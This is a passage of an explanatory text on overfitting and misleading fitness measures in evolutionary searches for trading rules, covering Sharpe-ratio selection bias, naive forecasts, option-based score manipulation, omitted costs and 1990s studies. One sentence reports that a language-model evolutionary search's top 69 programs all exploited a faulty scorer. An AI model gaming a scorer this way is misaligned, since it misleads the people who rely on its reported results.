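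*Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) tests ways of estimating the true spread from the scores. The James–Stein method compares the variance of the scores with the variance that noise alone would produce. If the scores vary no more than noise would, the method lowers the winner's score to the average. If their variance is twice the noise variance, the method halves the winner's lead over the average.

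Pav simulated searches over 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies with two to eight years of data. When the true ratios followed a normal distribution, the James–Stein method was nearly unbiased and had the smallest errors. Subtracting the expected lucky maximum from the winner's score gave estimates that were too low. This method assumes all strategies are equally good, so it subtracts too much when some are better. For example, if the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 strategies would score about 2.2 on five years of data. Subtraction would estimate its true ratio at 0.7, but the expected value is 1.2.

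The James–Stein method was less accurate when half the strategies were good and half bad. Pav tested only a handful of settings and does not regard the results as conclusive. Two of the more elaborate methods gave wild estimates whenever the two highest scores were almost equal. This could be a serious problem in an evolved population, where the winner often has near-copies.

### Errors with heavy tails

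In the example above, the winner from 25,000 candidates was slightly better than the winner from 1,000. This result depends on the errors having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how selecting for high scores affects true value, focusing on the learned scores used to train language models. They write a score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and examine the average V of candidates that score above a threshold t. If X has thin tails, as the normal distribution does, and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as t rises. If X has heavy tails and those of V are sufficiently lighter, the average V eventually falls back to what it was before selection. The very highest scorers are then no better on average than candidates picked at random, which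 is why they call this outcome catastrophic.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference by how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors are normally distributed, fewer than 1 percent of those above 4 standard deviations are also above 5, so a very high score is more likely to combine a fairly large error with a fairly large true value than to come from a huge error alone. If the chance of an error larger than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5, and the top scores consist almost entirely of error.

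A trading search can produce heavy-tailed scores if it calculates the Sharpe ratio from individual trades. A rule that made three trades, with gains of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 percent, has an average of 1.1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a ratio of 11 per trade. With so few trades, the standard deviation can be this small by chance. About one in 200 worthless rules with three trades will have a ratio more than ten times its nominal standard error, which almost never happens with a thousand trades. A search that ranks both kinds of rule by this ratio will fill its top places with rules that rarely trade.

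The normal approximation is much safer for Sharpe ratios based on five years of daily returns. Daily returns have heavy tails, but averaging over 1,260 days makes the error in the ratio roughly normal. In simulations, Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, found that the best lucky score still grows slowly with the number of candidates when returns have heavy tails. He warns that the approximation may understate how high a score luck can produce when there are many candidates and few days. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, show that the normal approximation holds only under certain conditions on the returns. They derive the error in the ratio for markets in which calm and turbulent days come in runs.

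Even with thin-tailed errors, a high score may not indicate a high true value if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre candidates have noisy scores, while very good and very bad ones are measured exactly. The errors are unbiased and thin-tailed, but only a mediocre candidate can realistically reach an extreme score, so the average true value of candidates above the bar tends to zero as the bar rises. Something similar could happen in a search if unskilled rules tend to trade less often than skilled ones, because fewer trades make a score noisier.

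Cutting off extreme scores removes the heavy tail but may remove something the designer cares about. Kwa and colleagues mention that a stock-trading program whose reward has upper and lower limits would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

### Related candidates and searches that climb

The expected scores in the table are for independent trials, but evolved formulas are far from independent. The earlier formulas (M5 − P) / P and (M5 + P) / P rank stocks identically, so scoring both amounts to one trial. In the random-walk experiment, 8,800 independent rules scored on four years of prices would have an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, about what 100 independent rules would produce. The figure of 100 is very rough because it comes from a single random series.

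Nikolopoulos calculates an effective number of trials from the correlations between the candidates' scores:

K(eff) = K² / (sum of all squared correlations)

The sum includes each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. The sum equals K for K unrelated candidates, so the effective number is also K. If the K candidates are identical, the sum equals K² and the effective number is 1.

The measure can be far too low between these extremes. If 1,000 scores all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the effective number is 4. But half of each score's variance is still independent of the others, so the expected maximum is about 2.3 standard errors, roughly what 50 independent trials would produce. Nikolopoulos notes that the effective number does not determine the maximum for every pattern of correlation. Still, the threshold is not very sensitive to the count. If 25,000 trials are equivalent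 to 1,000 independent ones, the five-year threshold falls only from 1.8 to 1.5.

A more serious problem is that evolution builds new candidates from those that have already scored well. Suppose a rule has sixty switches, one for each month of a five-year history, each set to "buy" or "sell short". On a random walk, no setting has any predictive value, yet the best of 61 random settings would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0. A search could instead start from one random setting, flip each switch once, in turn, and keep every flip that raises the score. It would also score 61 candidates, but it would find the profitable position for all sixty months and reach a ratio of about 2.8. The chance of drawing that setting at random is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

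The bound of √(2 ln N) does not require independence, and it still holds here if N counts all 2⁶⁰ settings the search could have reached. The bound on the ratio is then 4.1. If N were 61, the number of settings actually scored, the bound would be 1.3, which the search easily exceeds.

Real formulas are less flexible than sixty switches. The formula (M5 − P) / P applies the same arithmetic to every month, so a change that improves its fit to March may worsen its fit to April. How much evolution can raise the score therefore depends on the formulas available to it.

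Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from outside finance in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They compared three evolutionary systems with a method that asks a language model for a fresh program each time, giving both sides the same number of tokens, the units of text used to measure language-model use. On 12 of 15 combinations of system and task, evolution won by 5 percent or less, or not at all. The other three were all on one geometry problem, where it won by 23 to 28 percent. The fresh programs had almost stopped improving by the end, while the evolved ones were still getting better, so a longer comparison might have favoured evolution more.

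Scores on these tasks are less noisy than backtest scores, so the margins can't be carried over to prices. But the study does show both departures from independent draws. Scores kept climbing under evolution after random sampling had levelled off, and in one run the 69 best programs all used the same exploit of a faulty scorer. A threshold based on the number of trials is made too high by copies and too low by climbing, and a designer can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger.

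One can measure luck directly by running the entire search on artificial prices that are unpredictable by construction. Nikolopoulos proposes repeating the whole procedure many times on such data and comparing the real result with the artificial ones. Some of his artificial markets contain the bounce between buying and selling prices described earlier, to catch procedures that profit from it. The method doesn't require an estimate of N, but it takes many times more computation, and the artificial prices have to resemble real ones in everything except predictability.

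### What happened to 888 real algorithms

If selection from noise is a serious problem in practice, strategies should do worse after their backtests end, and the drop should be larger for those whose makers tried more versions. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) looked for both effects in 888 algorithms from Quantopian, the researchers' employer, which ran a website where members wrote and tested trading algorithms. Each algorithm had at least six months of market data from after it was written. People wrote these algorithms, so the study is not a direct test of evolutionary search.

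The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. Overfitting would produce such a weak relationship, but so could noise in the test period, which lasted only six months. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months is 1.4. Suppose the backtests covered five years and involved no selection, and the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.35, which would be a valuable spread of skill. The backtest would still explain only about 2 percent of the variation.

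Other features of the backtests, including volatility and the largest fall from a peak, were more informative. A machine-learning model that combined many features explained 17 percent of the variation among algorithms it had not been trained on. Some of this result may reflect the algorithms' exposure to the market rather than skill. If the later periods overlapped, a model could do well by identifying which algorithms would rise and fall with the overall market.

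The comparison by amount of backtesting is better evidence of overfitting. The more backtests a member had run for an algorithm, the larger the gap between its backtested and later performance. Selecting the best of many versions would produce that pattern, but noise in a short test period would not by itself. The comparison was observational, though, and members who ran more backtests may also have written more complicated algorithms, with more settings to adjust, which could have overfitted more for a given number of trials.

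## Forecasts that score well by repeating the last price

A longer price history reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it does not help if a formula can score well without forecasting skill. The simplest example is a formula that gives today's closing price as its forecast of tomorrow's, which statisticians call the naive or persistence forecast. It does not predict whether the price will rise or fall, yet it scores nearly perfectly on some common measures.

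### How the last price explains 99.4 percent of the variance

Suppose a price starts at 100 and moves each day by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 1, or 1 percent of the starting price. Each move is independent of the others, so the price follows a random walk. A designer might use explained variance as the fitness function:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the forecast) / (variance of the prices around their mean)

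The last-price forecast is wrong by exactly one day's move, so its average squared error is σ².

The variance of the prices is much larger. After t days, a random walk has a variance of tσ² around its starting point, a standard result that Borrageiro et al. (2021), in *Online Learning with Radial Basis Function Networks*, also give. Averaged over n days, that comes to about nσ²/2. But R² uses distances from the mean price of the whole period, and that mean itself strays from the starting point, with a variance of about nσ²/3. The difference is nσ²/6, so

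R² ≈ 1 − σ² / (nσ²/6) = 1 − 6/n

For 1,000 days, this gives an R² of 0.994. A longer history makes the forecast look even better, with an R² of 0.9985 for 4,000 days. These figures assume that the price wanders a typical amount. R² is lower when the price happens to stay near its starting point, but about 19 in 20 random walks of 1,000 days still give more than 0.97.

The four inputs from the running example are all past prices or averages of them, so each can serve as a forecast by itself:

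| Formula | Average squared error | R² over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| P, the latest close | 1.0 σ² | 0.994 |
| M5, the five-day average | 2.2 σ² | 0.987 |
| M20, the twenty-day average | 7.2 σ² | 0.957 |
| P20, the close twenty days ago | 21 σ² | 0.874 |

Selection on R² would push the population towards P. A formula that predicted the next day's move with an information coefficient of 0.05 would have a squared error 0.25 percent smaller than that of P, and an R² of 0.994015 instead of 0.994000. The better formula would rank higher, but a designer who sees an R² of 0.994 may think the work is finished.

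*A comparison between behavioral similarity methods vs standard deviation method* (2025) used a linear model to forecast Apple's closing price from the previous three days' prices of Apple and other series. It reports an R² of 0.960 on test data and interprets this as a sign that the model generalises well. On a random walk, a forecast that repeats the last price would be expected to reach the same R² over only 150 days.

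Charts can mislead in the same way. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that the naive forecast is the price series shifted by one step, so it follows the actual prices closely on a chart. They also note that it is the best possible forecast of a random walk.

### Models that did no better

In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 with five linear models and 24 designs of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step. They trained each network design 30 times and tested the models on 966 days between September 2021 and July 2025. Repeating the last price gave a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 53.16 index points. The linear models had errors of 54.6 to 55.2, and the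 network designs averaged 54.0 to 58.8.

The last-price forecasts had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual closes. The squared correlation is 0.995, close to the 0.994 that the random-walk formula gives for 966 days.

One of the 180 runs of the single-layer RNNs, the simplest networks, had an error of 52.99, which would have looked like a success if Sitaula and Opitz had reported only that run. They criticise such selective reporting, as well as leaving out the last-price forecast and smoothing the test prices before measuring the error. They estimate that the three practices together can make an error of about 55 points look like 34.

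Smoothing also makes some early results with evolved formulas hard to interpret. In *Forecasting non-stationary financial time series through genetic algorithm*, Porecha et al. evolved equations to forecast the NASDAQ index one day ahead. They first isolated the small variations using wavelets, which separate slow movements from fast ones, and then found the predictions of the trend "quite accurate". But a smooth trend is easier to forecast than the next price, and nobody can trade at a smoothed price.

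*Using String Invariants for Prediction Searching for Optimal Parameters* (2016) tuned a forecasting method with an evolutionary algorithm. On later data from a private financial series, the average error one step ahead was 0.0238 with the evolved settings and 0.0236 with settings from earlier work. The evolved settings did reduce the error two steps ahead.

The last price was also hard to beat for Chinese convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 29,514 forecasts with the actual prices. The last-price forecast had an error of 2.358 yuan, a small neural network 2.362 and a large one 2.365. These differences could be due to chance. For the small network, the data rule out an improvement in squared error of more than about 0.45 percent, but it might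 still have an advantage as small as the 0.25 percent in the example above.

Zhou, Stern and Laasri found the same thing on a smaller scale in a student project, *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions* (2018). They counted a forecast of Apple's price as correct if it was within 2 percent. Their regression was correct 75.5 percent of the time, which seemed good until they noticed that it was repeating the current price. Deliberately forecasting the current price was correct 76.6 percent of the time. *High-performance stock index trading* (2019) similarly checked another group's published model, which had an average error of 1.08 percent. The last-price forecast had an error of 0.83 percent over the same period.

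In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) forecast the monthly exchange rate between the American and Canadian dollars over 18 months. A linear regression had a significantly smaller squared error than repeating the previous month's rate, while models built from decision trees did about as well as repeating it.

However, each monthly rate was an average of daily rates. Even if daily rates follow a random walk, successive changes in their monthly averages have a correlation of about 0.25, and the regression may have used this correlation. A fairer benchmark would repeat the rate from the last day of the month. On a random walk, its squared error would be half that of repeating the monthly average.

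### Scoring against the last price

One fix is to forecast the change in price, or the return. The last-price forecast then predicts zero every day and explains none of the variance. A forecast that misses the price by one dollar also misses the change by one dollar, so the squared errors stay the same and only the variance in the denominator of R² changes.

Forecasting changes can also make a model easier to train. Zhong and colleagues found that their networks' squared errors were 10 to 52 percent larger than those of the last-price forecast when they trained the networks on price levels, but less than 1 percent larger when they trained them on changes. A network trained on levels has to learn to copy the last price before it can improve on that forecast. But forecasting changes does not reduce the influence of luck on which candidate wins.

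Another repair is to divide the model's error by that of the last-price forecast on the same days. One version of Theil's U, named after the economist Henri Theil, does this:

U = root mean squared error of the model / root mean squared error of the last-price forecast

A U below 1 means the model did better than repeating the last price. The best network design in the S&P 500 study had a U of 53.97 / 53.16, or 1.015. Another statistic with the same name divides by the size of the prices instead. Agyekum and colleagues use that version, which gives a value of about 0.01 to any forecast that is typically wrong by 1 percent. Someone who mistook it for the first version would think the model had far outperformed that baseline.

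*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) recommends the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the model's average absolute error by that of the last-price forecast on the data used to fit the model. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports this measure because it works with standard tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate.

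Because the denominator comes from an earlier period, a change in volatility can distort the score. In the convertible-bond study, the last-price forecast had an error of 2.0 yuan in late 2024 and 3.0 yuan a year later. If a calm period had instead followed a turbulent one, and the error had fallen from 3.0 to 2.0 yuan, the last-price forecast would have scored about 0.67, an apparent improvement of a third with no change in the forecasting method.

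A forecast can also beat the last price without using any information specific to the day. If an index rises by 0.05 percent a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, adding 0.05 percent to the last price reduces the squared error by 0.25 percent, as much as an information coefficient of 0.05 would. The last price plus the average past rise should therefore be a second benchmark, although it is not always harder to beat. On the convertible bonds, adding each bond's average past return made the forecasts slightly worse.

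A few extreme cases can dominate squared errors. The small network beat the last price on 50 of the 90 bonds tested but lost overall, and five volatile bonds produced 74 percent of the excess error on the bonds where it lost. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a large forecasting competition in which five of 1,001 series dominated the rankings. It also discusses an alternative measure, the percentage of forecasts that are closer than the last price. This prevents a few cases from deciding the result, but it counts a miss of 50 yuan the same as a miss of 5 cents.

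### Right more often than wrong

The last-price forecast scores zero on directional accuracy, the percentage of rises and falls that a model predicts correctly. But in a rising market, a formula can score well by always predicting a rise. If the index above has normally distributed returns, that prediction is right on 52 percent of days and in 59 percent of months.

Zhong and colleagues therefore compare accuracy with the share of the most common outcome instead of assuming that chance is 50 percent. Another solution is to average the accuracy on rising days with the accuracy on falling days, so that a model that always predicts the same direction scores exactly 50 percent. Both methods ignore the size of the moves. A model that is right on 55 quiet days and wrong on 45 turbulent ones could lose a lot of money.

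The win rate, the percentage of trades that make a profit, has the same weakness. Suppose a rule buys a stock, sells it if the price rises by 1 percent, and otherwise holds it until it has fallen by 9 percent. On a random walk that can't jump past these limits, the rule wins nine times out of ten. Its average profit is zero, because one loss of 9 percent cancels nine gains of 1 percent. An evolutionary search that can adjust the two limits could push the win rate arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

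Average profit per trade is a better measure because it counts the size of the loss. But it can only do this if the data include a loss, and about one in eight runs of 20 trades under this rule will contain none.

### Selling insurance against rare losses

The Sharpe ratio accounts for the size of losses, but it treats all variation in returns as risk, including large gains. Returns of 1, 2, 1 and 8 percent average 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.9 and a ratio of about 1. If the investor gave away most of the last gain, reducing it to 2 percent, the average would fall to 1.5 percent but the ratio would rise to 3. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) proposes using the highest ratio an investor could reach by discarding part of the return, so that discarding money no longer improves the score.

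Fund managers can be paid for giving up large gains by selling call options, which give the buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. The manager receives a fee and gives up any gain above that price. Managers can also sell put options, which give the buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. In that case, the manager receives a fee for insuring the buyer against a fall in the asset's price.

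*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) calculates how much a manager can raise a Sharpe ratio by selling options, without forecasting anything. In one example, an index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling a suitable combination of puts and calls raises it to 0.743, and no combination of options on the index could raise it above 0.748. These are true ratios, without sampling error, so a longer track record would not reveal the manipulation.

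Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. It had apparently sold puts on American stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

A search limited to trading shares can produce similar returns. The rule that takes profits at 1 percent and losses at 9 percent also produces frequent small gains and rare large losses. Goetzmann and colleagues note that shares in small companies behave partly like sold puts compared with shares in large companies, so a formula might gain some of this advantage just by selecting small companies.

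Deducting trading costs is not enough to solve the problem. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), a later paper by the same economists, finds that manipulation can have a large effect even when costs are high. It proposes a different measure, which Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, writes as

Θ = ln( average of [(1 + r) / (1 + f)]^(1 − ρ) ) / ((1 − ρ) × Δt)

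Here r is the return in each period, f is the riskless return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ describes how much the investor dislikes risk. The result is the certain yearly return, above the riskless rate, that the investor would consider as good as the risky returns. With ρ above 1, the exponent is negative, so a large loss counts for much more than a gain of the same size.

This comparison uses two invented rules and a riskless rate of zero. The first rule gains 4 percent or loses 2 percent each month, with equal probability. The second gains 1.4 percent in 99 months out of 100 and loses 30 percent in the remaining month.

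| Measure | Gains 4 or loses 2 percent | Gains 1.4 percent, rarely loses 30 | Second rule, if no crash occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 1.15 | 1.20 | infinite |
| Θ with ρ = 2 | 10.9% | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| Θ with ρ = 3 | 10.4% | 10.1% | 16.7% |
| Θ with ρ = 4 | 9.8% | 8.6% | 16.7% |

The Sharpe ratio gives the higher score to the rule that crashes. Θ does too when ρ is 2, but not when ρ is 3 or 4. Studies have used values of ρ from 2 to 4, so a designer's choice within that range can determine which rule scores higher.

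A more serious limit, shown in the last column, is that a score calculated only from past returns cannot include a loss that has not happened yet. A twelve-month test has an 89 percent chance of containing no crash, and without a crash the second rule wins by every measure.

A partial remedy is to check whether the record looks too smooth. Rácz describes the doubt ratio, which is high if Θ hardly falls when ρ rises from 2 to 3. In the last column, Θ does not fall at all, so the doubt ratio is infinite. An earlier study found extremely high doubt ratios for 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged 80 percent of those 34 as suspicious.

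### Profit before costs

If a backtest leaves out trading costs, a search can increase its score by trading often for gains too small to cover those costs. (A rule can also increase total profit by trading larger amounts.) Leaving out costs is common in research on trading with language models. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) is an audit of 91 papers in this field. Of the 75 that tested a trading strategy, 38 deducted no costs, 30 deducted a flat rate and only seven estimated costs from market data.

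Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and five hypotheses before coding began. Language models then answered the questions, and a script checked that the quotation supporting each answer appeared in the paper. A second, independent pass over 18 papers gave the same answers about costs every time.

The audit also found that the median test lasted only 12 months, short enough to miss the crash in the example above. In 51 papers, the test period may have overlapped with the language model's training data, and 50 of them did nothing to control for this form of look-ahead. Of the 23 papers that reported a number of trials, 13 counted only repeated runs of one configuration, not how many strategies the researchers had tried.

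The percentages apply to one curated collection, mostly preprints from 2024 to 2026, and Zhang sells research tools in this field. The audit also could not establish that leaving out costs leads to higher published Sharpe ratios, because only 13 papers gave a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and two of those left out costs.

The flat rates were typically between 0.05 and 0.20 percent of the amount traded. At those rates, trading a rule's entire capital once a day would cost about 13 to 50 percent of that capital a year. A flat rate can still be gamed because it is the same for a large company's shares as for shares that rarely change hands. Rarely traded shares have a wider spread, and a large order can move their price. A search will tend to favour them if they look profitable at a rate that is too low.

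Using data to estimate the spread and the effect of large orders makes this harder. Zhang also recommends reporting the cost at which the profit disappears, so readers can compare it with their own estimates. But all such estimates come from other people's trades, and past prices do not show how the market would have reacted to the rule's own orders.

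## Trading rules evolved on the S&P 500 and on exchange rates

Two groups of economists in the 1990s avoided the mistakes of leaving out trading costs and testing for only a few months. Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, evolved rules for trading the S&P 500 and found that the rules did worse than holding the index. Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1997), in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, applied nearly the same method to exchange rates and found profits over almost 15 years of held-out data.

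### Two searches with the same machinery

Both groups evolved rules that output yes or no each day. For the S&P 500, yes means owning the index and no means holding Treasury bills, which earn the riskless rate. For a currency, yes means betting that it will rise and no means betting that it will fall, so the rule always has a position.

A rule is a tree like the formulas in the running example, but it ends in a comparison. Its inputs are the latest price and the average, highest or lowest price over some number of past days. It can combine these using arithmetic, "greater than" and "less than", and logical terms such as "and", "not" and "if-then-else". A simple rule might be to own the index if today's close is above its 50-day average. Both groups first divided each price by its average over the last 250 days. The S&P 500 rose from 17 to 615 between 1928 and 1995, so a rule containing a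 fixed price level would soon have become useless.

| | S&P 500 | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | Five years, starting in 1929, 1934 and so on up to 1974 | 1975 to 1977 |
| Selection period | The next two years | 1978 to 1980 |
| Held-out period | All later years to 1995 | 1981 to late 1995 |
| Fitness | Return above that of holding the index | Return above interest on cash |
| Cost of a purchase and later sale, during the search | 0.5% | 0.1% |
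| The same cost in the held-out test | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Each run started with 500 random rules and continued for up to 50 generations, or about 25,000 trials. After each generation, the computer took the rule with the highest score in the training period, scored it again in the selection period, and saved it if it beat the best rule saved so far. A rule that had only matched chance patterns in the training period would probably do badly in the selection period. But the selection period is also part of the search data, because the run uses it to pick the best of up to 51 rules. Both groups therefore tested the saved rules on a third period.

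The fitness function for the S&P 500 was

fitness = (index returns on days in the market) + (riskless returns on days out) − 0.005 × n − (return from holding the index)

where n is the number of times the rule buys and later sells. The returns are logarithmic, so that they add up over time. Neely and colleagues did not subtract the return from holding a currency, because there is no neutral choice of which currency to hold. An American who holds German marks gains exactly when a German who holds dollars loses.

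### The S&P 500 rules

Allen and Karjalainen ran their search 100 times, ten times for each training period, and obtained 89 rules. On held-out data, the rules trailed the index by about 2 percent a year on average, and only 17 of the 89 beat it.

Trading costs account for most of the shortfall. The rules bought and sold 3.8 times a year on average, at a cost of 0.5 percent each time, or 1.9 percent a year. Before costs, they roughly matched the index while owning it on only 57 percent of days. The index rose by an average of 0.06 percent on the days they owned it and fell by an average of 0.01 percent on the other days.

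The rules did seem to have some forecasting ability. When Allen and Karjalainen reduced the cost of a purchase and sale to 0.2 percent, the search produced rules that traded 18 times a year. These rules trailed the index by 1 percent after costs, but would have beaten it by about 2.6 percent before costs.

Their backtest calculated each day's signal from the closing price and traded at that same price, so they retested the best rules with a one-day delay. The difference in average return between days in and out of the market fell from 0.07 to 0.02 percent, and it disappeared for the rules evolved at the lower cost. They concluded that the rules mostly exploited a known tendency of the index to move in the same direction on successive days.

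Stale prices are a well-known cause of that tendency. The closing value of an index uses the last trade of every stock, and some of those trades happened hours earlier. If the market rises late in the day, the prices of these stocks catch up the next morning, and the index seems to continue its rise. To the extent that stale prices caused the pattern, the rules predicted the published index correctly, but the simulation included trades at old prices that nobody could have made.

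Leaving dividends out of the data also favours the rules. Someone who always holds the index receives every dividend, while a rule that holds it 57 percent of the time misses those paid during the other 43 percent. If the dividend yield were 4 percent, the omission would overstate the rules' return relative to holding the index by about 1.7 percentage points a year.

Allen and Karjalainen suggest that some investors might still like the rules because they were less risky. The rules' yearly returns had a standard deviation of 10.0 percent, against 14.7 percent for the index. However, a rule that owned the index on a random 57 percent of days would have a standard deviation of about 14.7 × √0.57, or 11 percent, so most of the reduction requires no forecasting. Miles and Smith (2010), in *Testing The Adaptive Efficiency Of U.S. Stock Markets*, review three later studies that evolved rules for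 the S&P 500 and adjusted the returns for risk. The rules did not beat holding the index in any of the three.

According to Neely and colleagues, a 1995 draft of Allen and Karjalainen's paper reported rules that beat the index between 1970 and 1989, even after transaction costs. The published version used ten training periods to guard against a lucky choice of dates, and its rules no longer beat the index after those costs.

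### The exchange-rate rules

Neely and colleagues evolved 100 rules for each of six exchange rates. The average rule made money on every one of them after costs:

| Exchange rate | Average excess return per year | Rules that made money, out of 100 | Sharpe ratio | Average return in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar–mark | 6.0% | 96 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Dollar–yen | 2.3% | 65 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
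| Dollar–pound | 2.3% | 85 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Dollar–Swiss franc | 1.4% | 84 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| Mark–yen | 4.1% | 85 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Pound–Swiss franc | 1.0% | 89 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

The last column multiplies the Sharpe ratio by the square root of 14.8, the number of years in the test. By this measure the evidence looks much weaker than in the original paper, which reports a figure of 28 for the dollar–mark rules. The 28 apparently comes from treating the 100 rules as separate pieces of evidence, but they all traded on the same history, and most of the time at least 90 of them gave the same signal. For nine of the ten dollar–mark rules that the paper examines individually, the figure is between 1.9 and 2.2.

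The tenth rule had the best score in the selection period, but it lost 2.7 percent a year on held-out data and was one of only four dollar–mark rules to lose money. It also traded about four times as often as the average rule. A trader who used only this rule, the one most evolutionary searches would select, would have missed the profits. Neely and colleagues conclude that a separate selection period reduces overfitting without eliminating it.

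They charged twice the realistic cost during the search because they had expected frequent trading to be a sign of overfitting. When they charged four times the realistic cost, the average dollar–mark rule traded 76 times over the whole test instead of 107, and 99 of the 100 rules made money. The average return rose by only 0.15 percent a year.

To check whether the profits were a reward for bearing risk, Neely and colleagues calculated betas, which measure how strongly an investment moves with the stock market, for all six exchange rates against four stock indices. Of the 24 betas, one was significantly positive and one significantly negative, about what chance would produce. A stock investor could therefore have traded on the rules as well without adding much risk to the portfolio. However, the dollar–mark rules' average return over one-year periods ranged from about −12 percent to more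 than 30 percent.

Their strongest evidence comes from artificial data. They generated 400 random-walk histories of the dollar–mark rate by drawing at random from its actual daily changes, and ran all 100 finished rules on each. The rules' combined return exceeded their return on the real history in only 5 of the 400. Nikolopoulos recommends repeating the search on artificial data when a search has maximised the score, but that was unnecessary here because the rules were fixed before the test period began. However, the dollar–mark result was the best of six exchange rates. If the six rates were independent, at least one would do this well by luck about 7 percent of the time.

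The same method helped to rule out short-term correlations, which had explained the S&P 500 results. A second set of artificial histories reproduced the exchange rate's short-term correlations, and ten of the rules earned only about a tenth as much on them as on the real data. The rules seem to have followed longer trends. One rule, a tree with 71 nodes, was nearly equivalent to "bet on the mark if its lowest price in the last two days is above its 250-day average".

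Neely and colleagues also applied the dollar–mark rules to the other five exchange rates, and the average return on those rates rose from 2.2 to 3.8 percent a year. This would be surprising if the rules had only matched accidents in the mark's history. But the researchers chose the dollar–mark rules after seeing how well those rules had done, and the dollar's big rise and fall in the 1980s affected several of the other rates in the same years.

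### Faster trading and later years

Most currency traders who use past prices to forecast hold their positions for hours rather than weeks. In *Intraday Technical Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market*, Neely and Weller (1999) therefore evolved rules on half-hourly prices for four currencies against the dollar. They searched for rules using data from February to May 1996 and tested them on the rest of the year.

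Rules evolved without trading costs earned 67 to 132 percent a year on held-out data, before costs. But they traded about once an hour, and a cost of 0.004 to 0.010 percent per trade would have eliminated their profits. Neely and Weller estimate that a large institution paid 0.020 to 0.025 percent. The search had found a real pattern in prices, but it was too small to cover the cost of trading.

Rules evolved with a trading cost of 0.02 percent returned only 6 to 32 percent a year before costs, but they traded much less and broke even at costs of 0.021 to 0.033 percent. A large institution could have broken even or made a small profit with them if it could trade at all hours at the same cost. But trading is thin at night and at weekends, and probably more expensive. When Neely and Weller allowed trades only during the busiest twelve hours of each weekday, the profits disappeared for three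 of the four currencies. The pound remained profitable, but that result depended on ten rules that traded about 67 times. Neely and Weller found no convincing evidence of profit after costs.

The profits from daily trading declined too. Neely, Weller and Ulrich (2009), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, concluded that the profits of the 1970s and 1980s were genuine, but that the simplest and best-known rules had stopped being profitable by the early 1990s. Profits from less-studied rules had fallen but probably not disappeared. The title refers to the economist Andrew Lo's theory that traders gradually discover profitable patterns and compete the profits away.

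In the working-paper version, Neely, Weller and Ulrich (2006) tried to distinguish this process from overfitting. They took the rules from five published studies, including the evolved rules of 1997, and tested them on data from after each study ended. If researchers had picked the rules because they happened to fit a certain sample, profits should stop suddenly where that sample ends. If other traders discovered the patterns, profits could fade at any time and at any speed. All five sets of rules did worse in the later years, but only one set, which was not the evolved one, showed a clear break at the end of its original sample.

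This test has little power for the evolved rules. The returns of the dollar–mark rules had a standard deviation of about 12 percent a year. With 15 years of data before a possible break and 10 years after it, the difference in average annual return has a standard error of about 5 percent. Even a sudden drop from 6 percent to zero would be only 1.2 standard errors. The original design provides better evidence against overfitting, since the search ended in 1980 and the rules remained profitable afterwards.

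### What a failure on held-out data can mean

The S&P 500 rules failed their test, but the reason is unclear from that result alone. Past prices may have contained no useful pattern, so that the search selected rules that matched noise. The search may instead have been too weak to find a real pattern, or it may have found one that later vanished.

Evolutionary search can miss patterns. In the half-hourly data, a simple linear forecast broke even at a higher trading cost than the evolved rules did when both were developed at the 0.02 percent cost and could trade at all hours. Neely and Weller suggest that the evolved rules did worse partly because they also had access to useless inputs.

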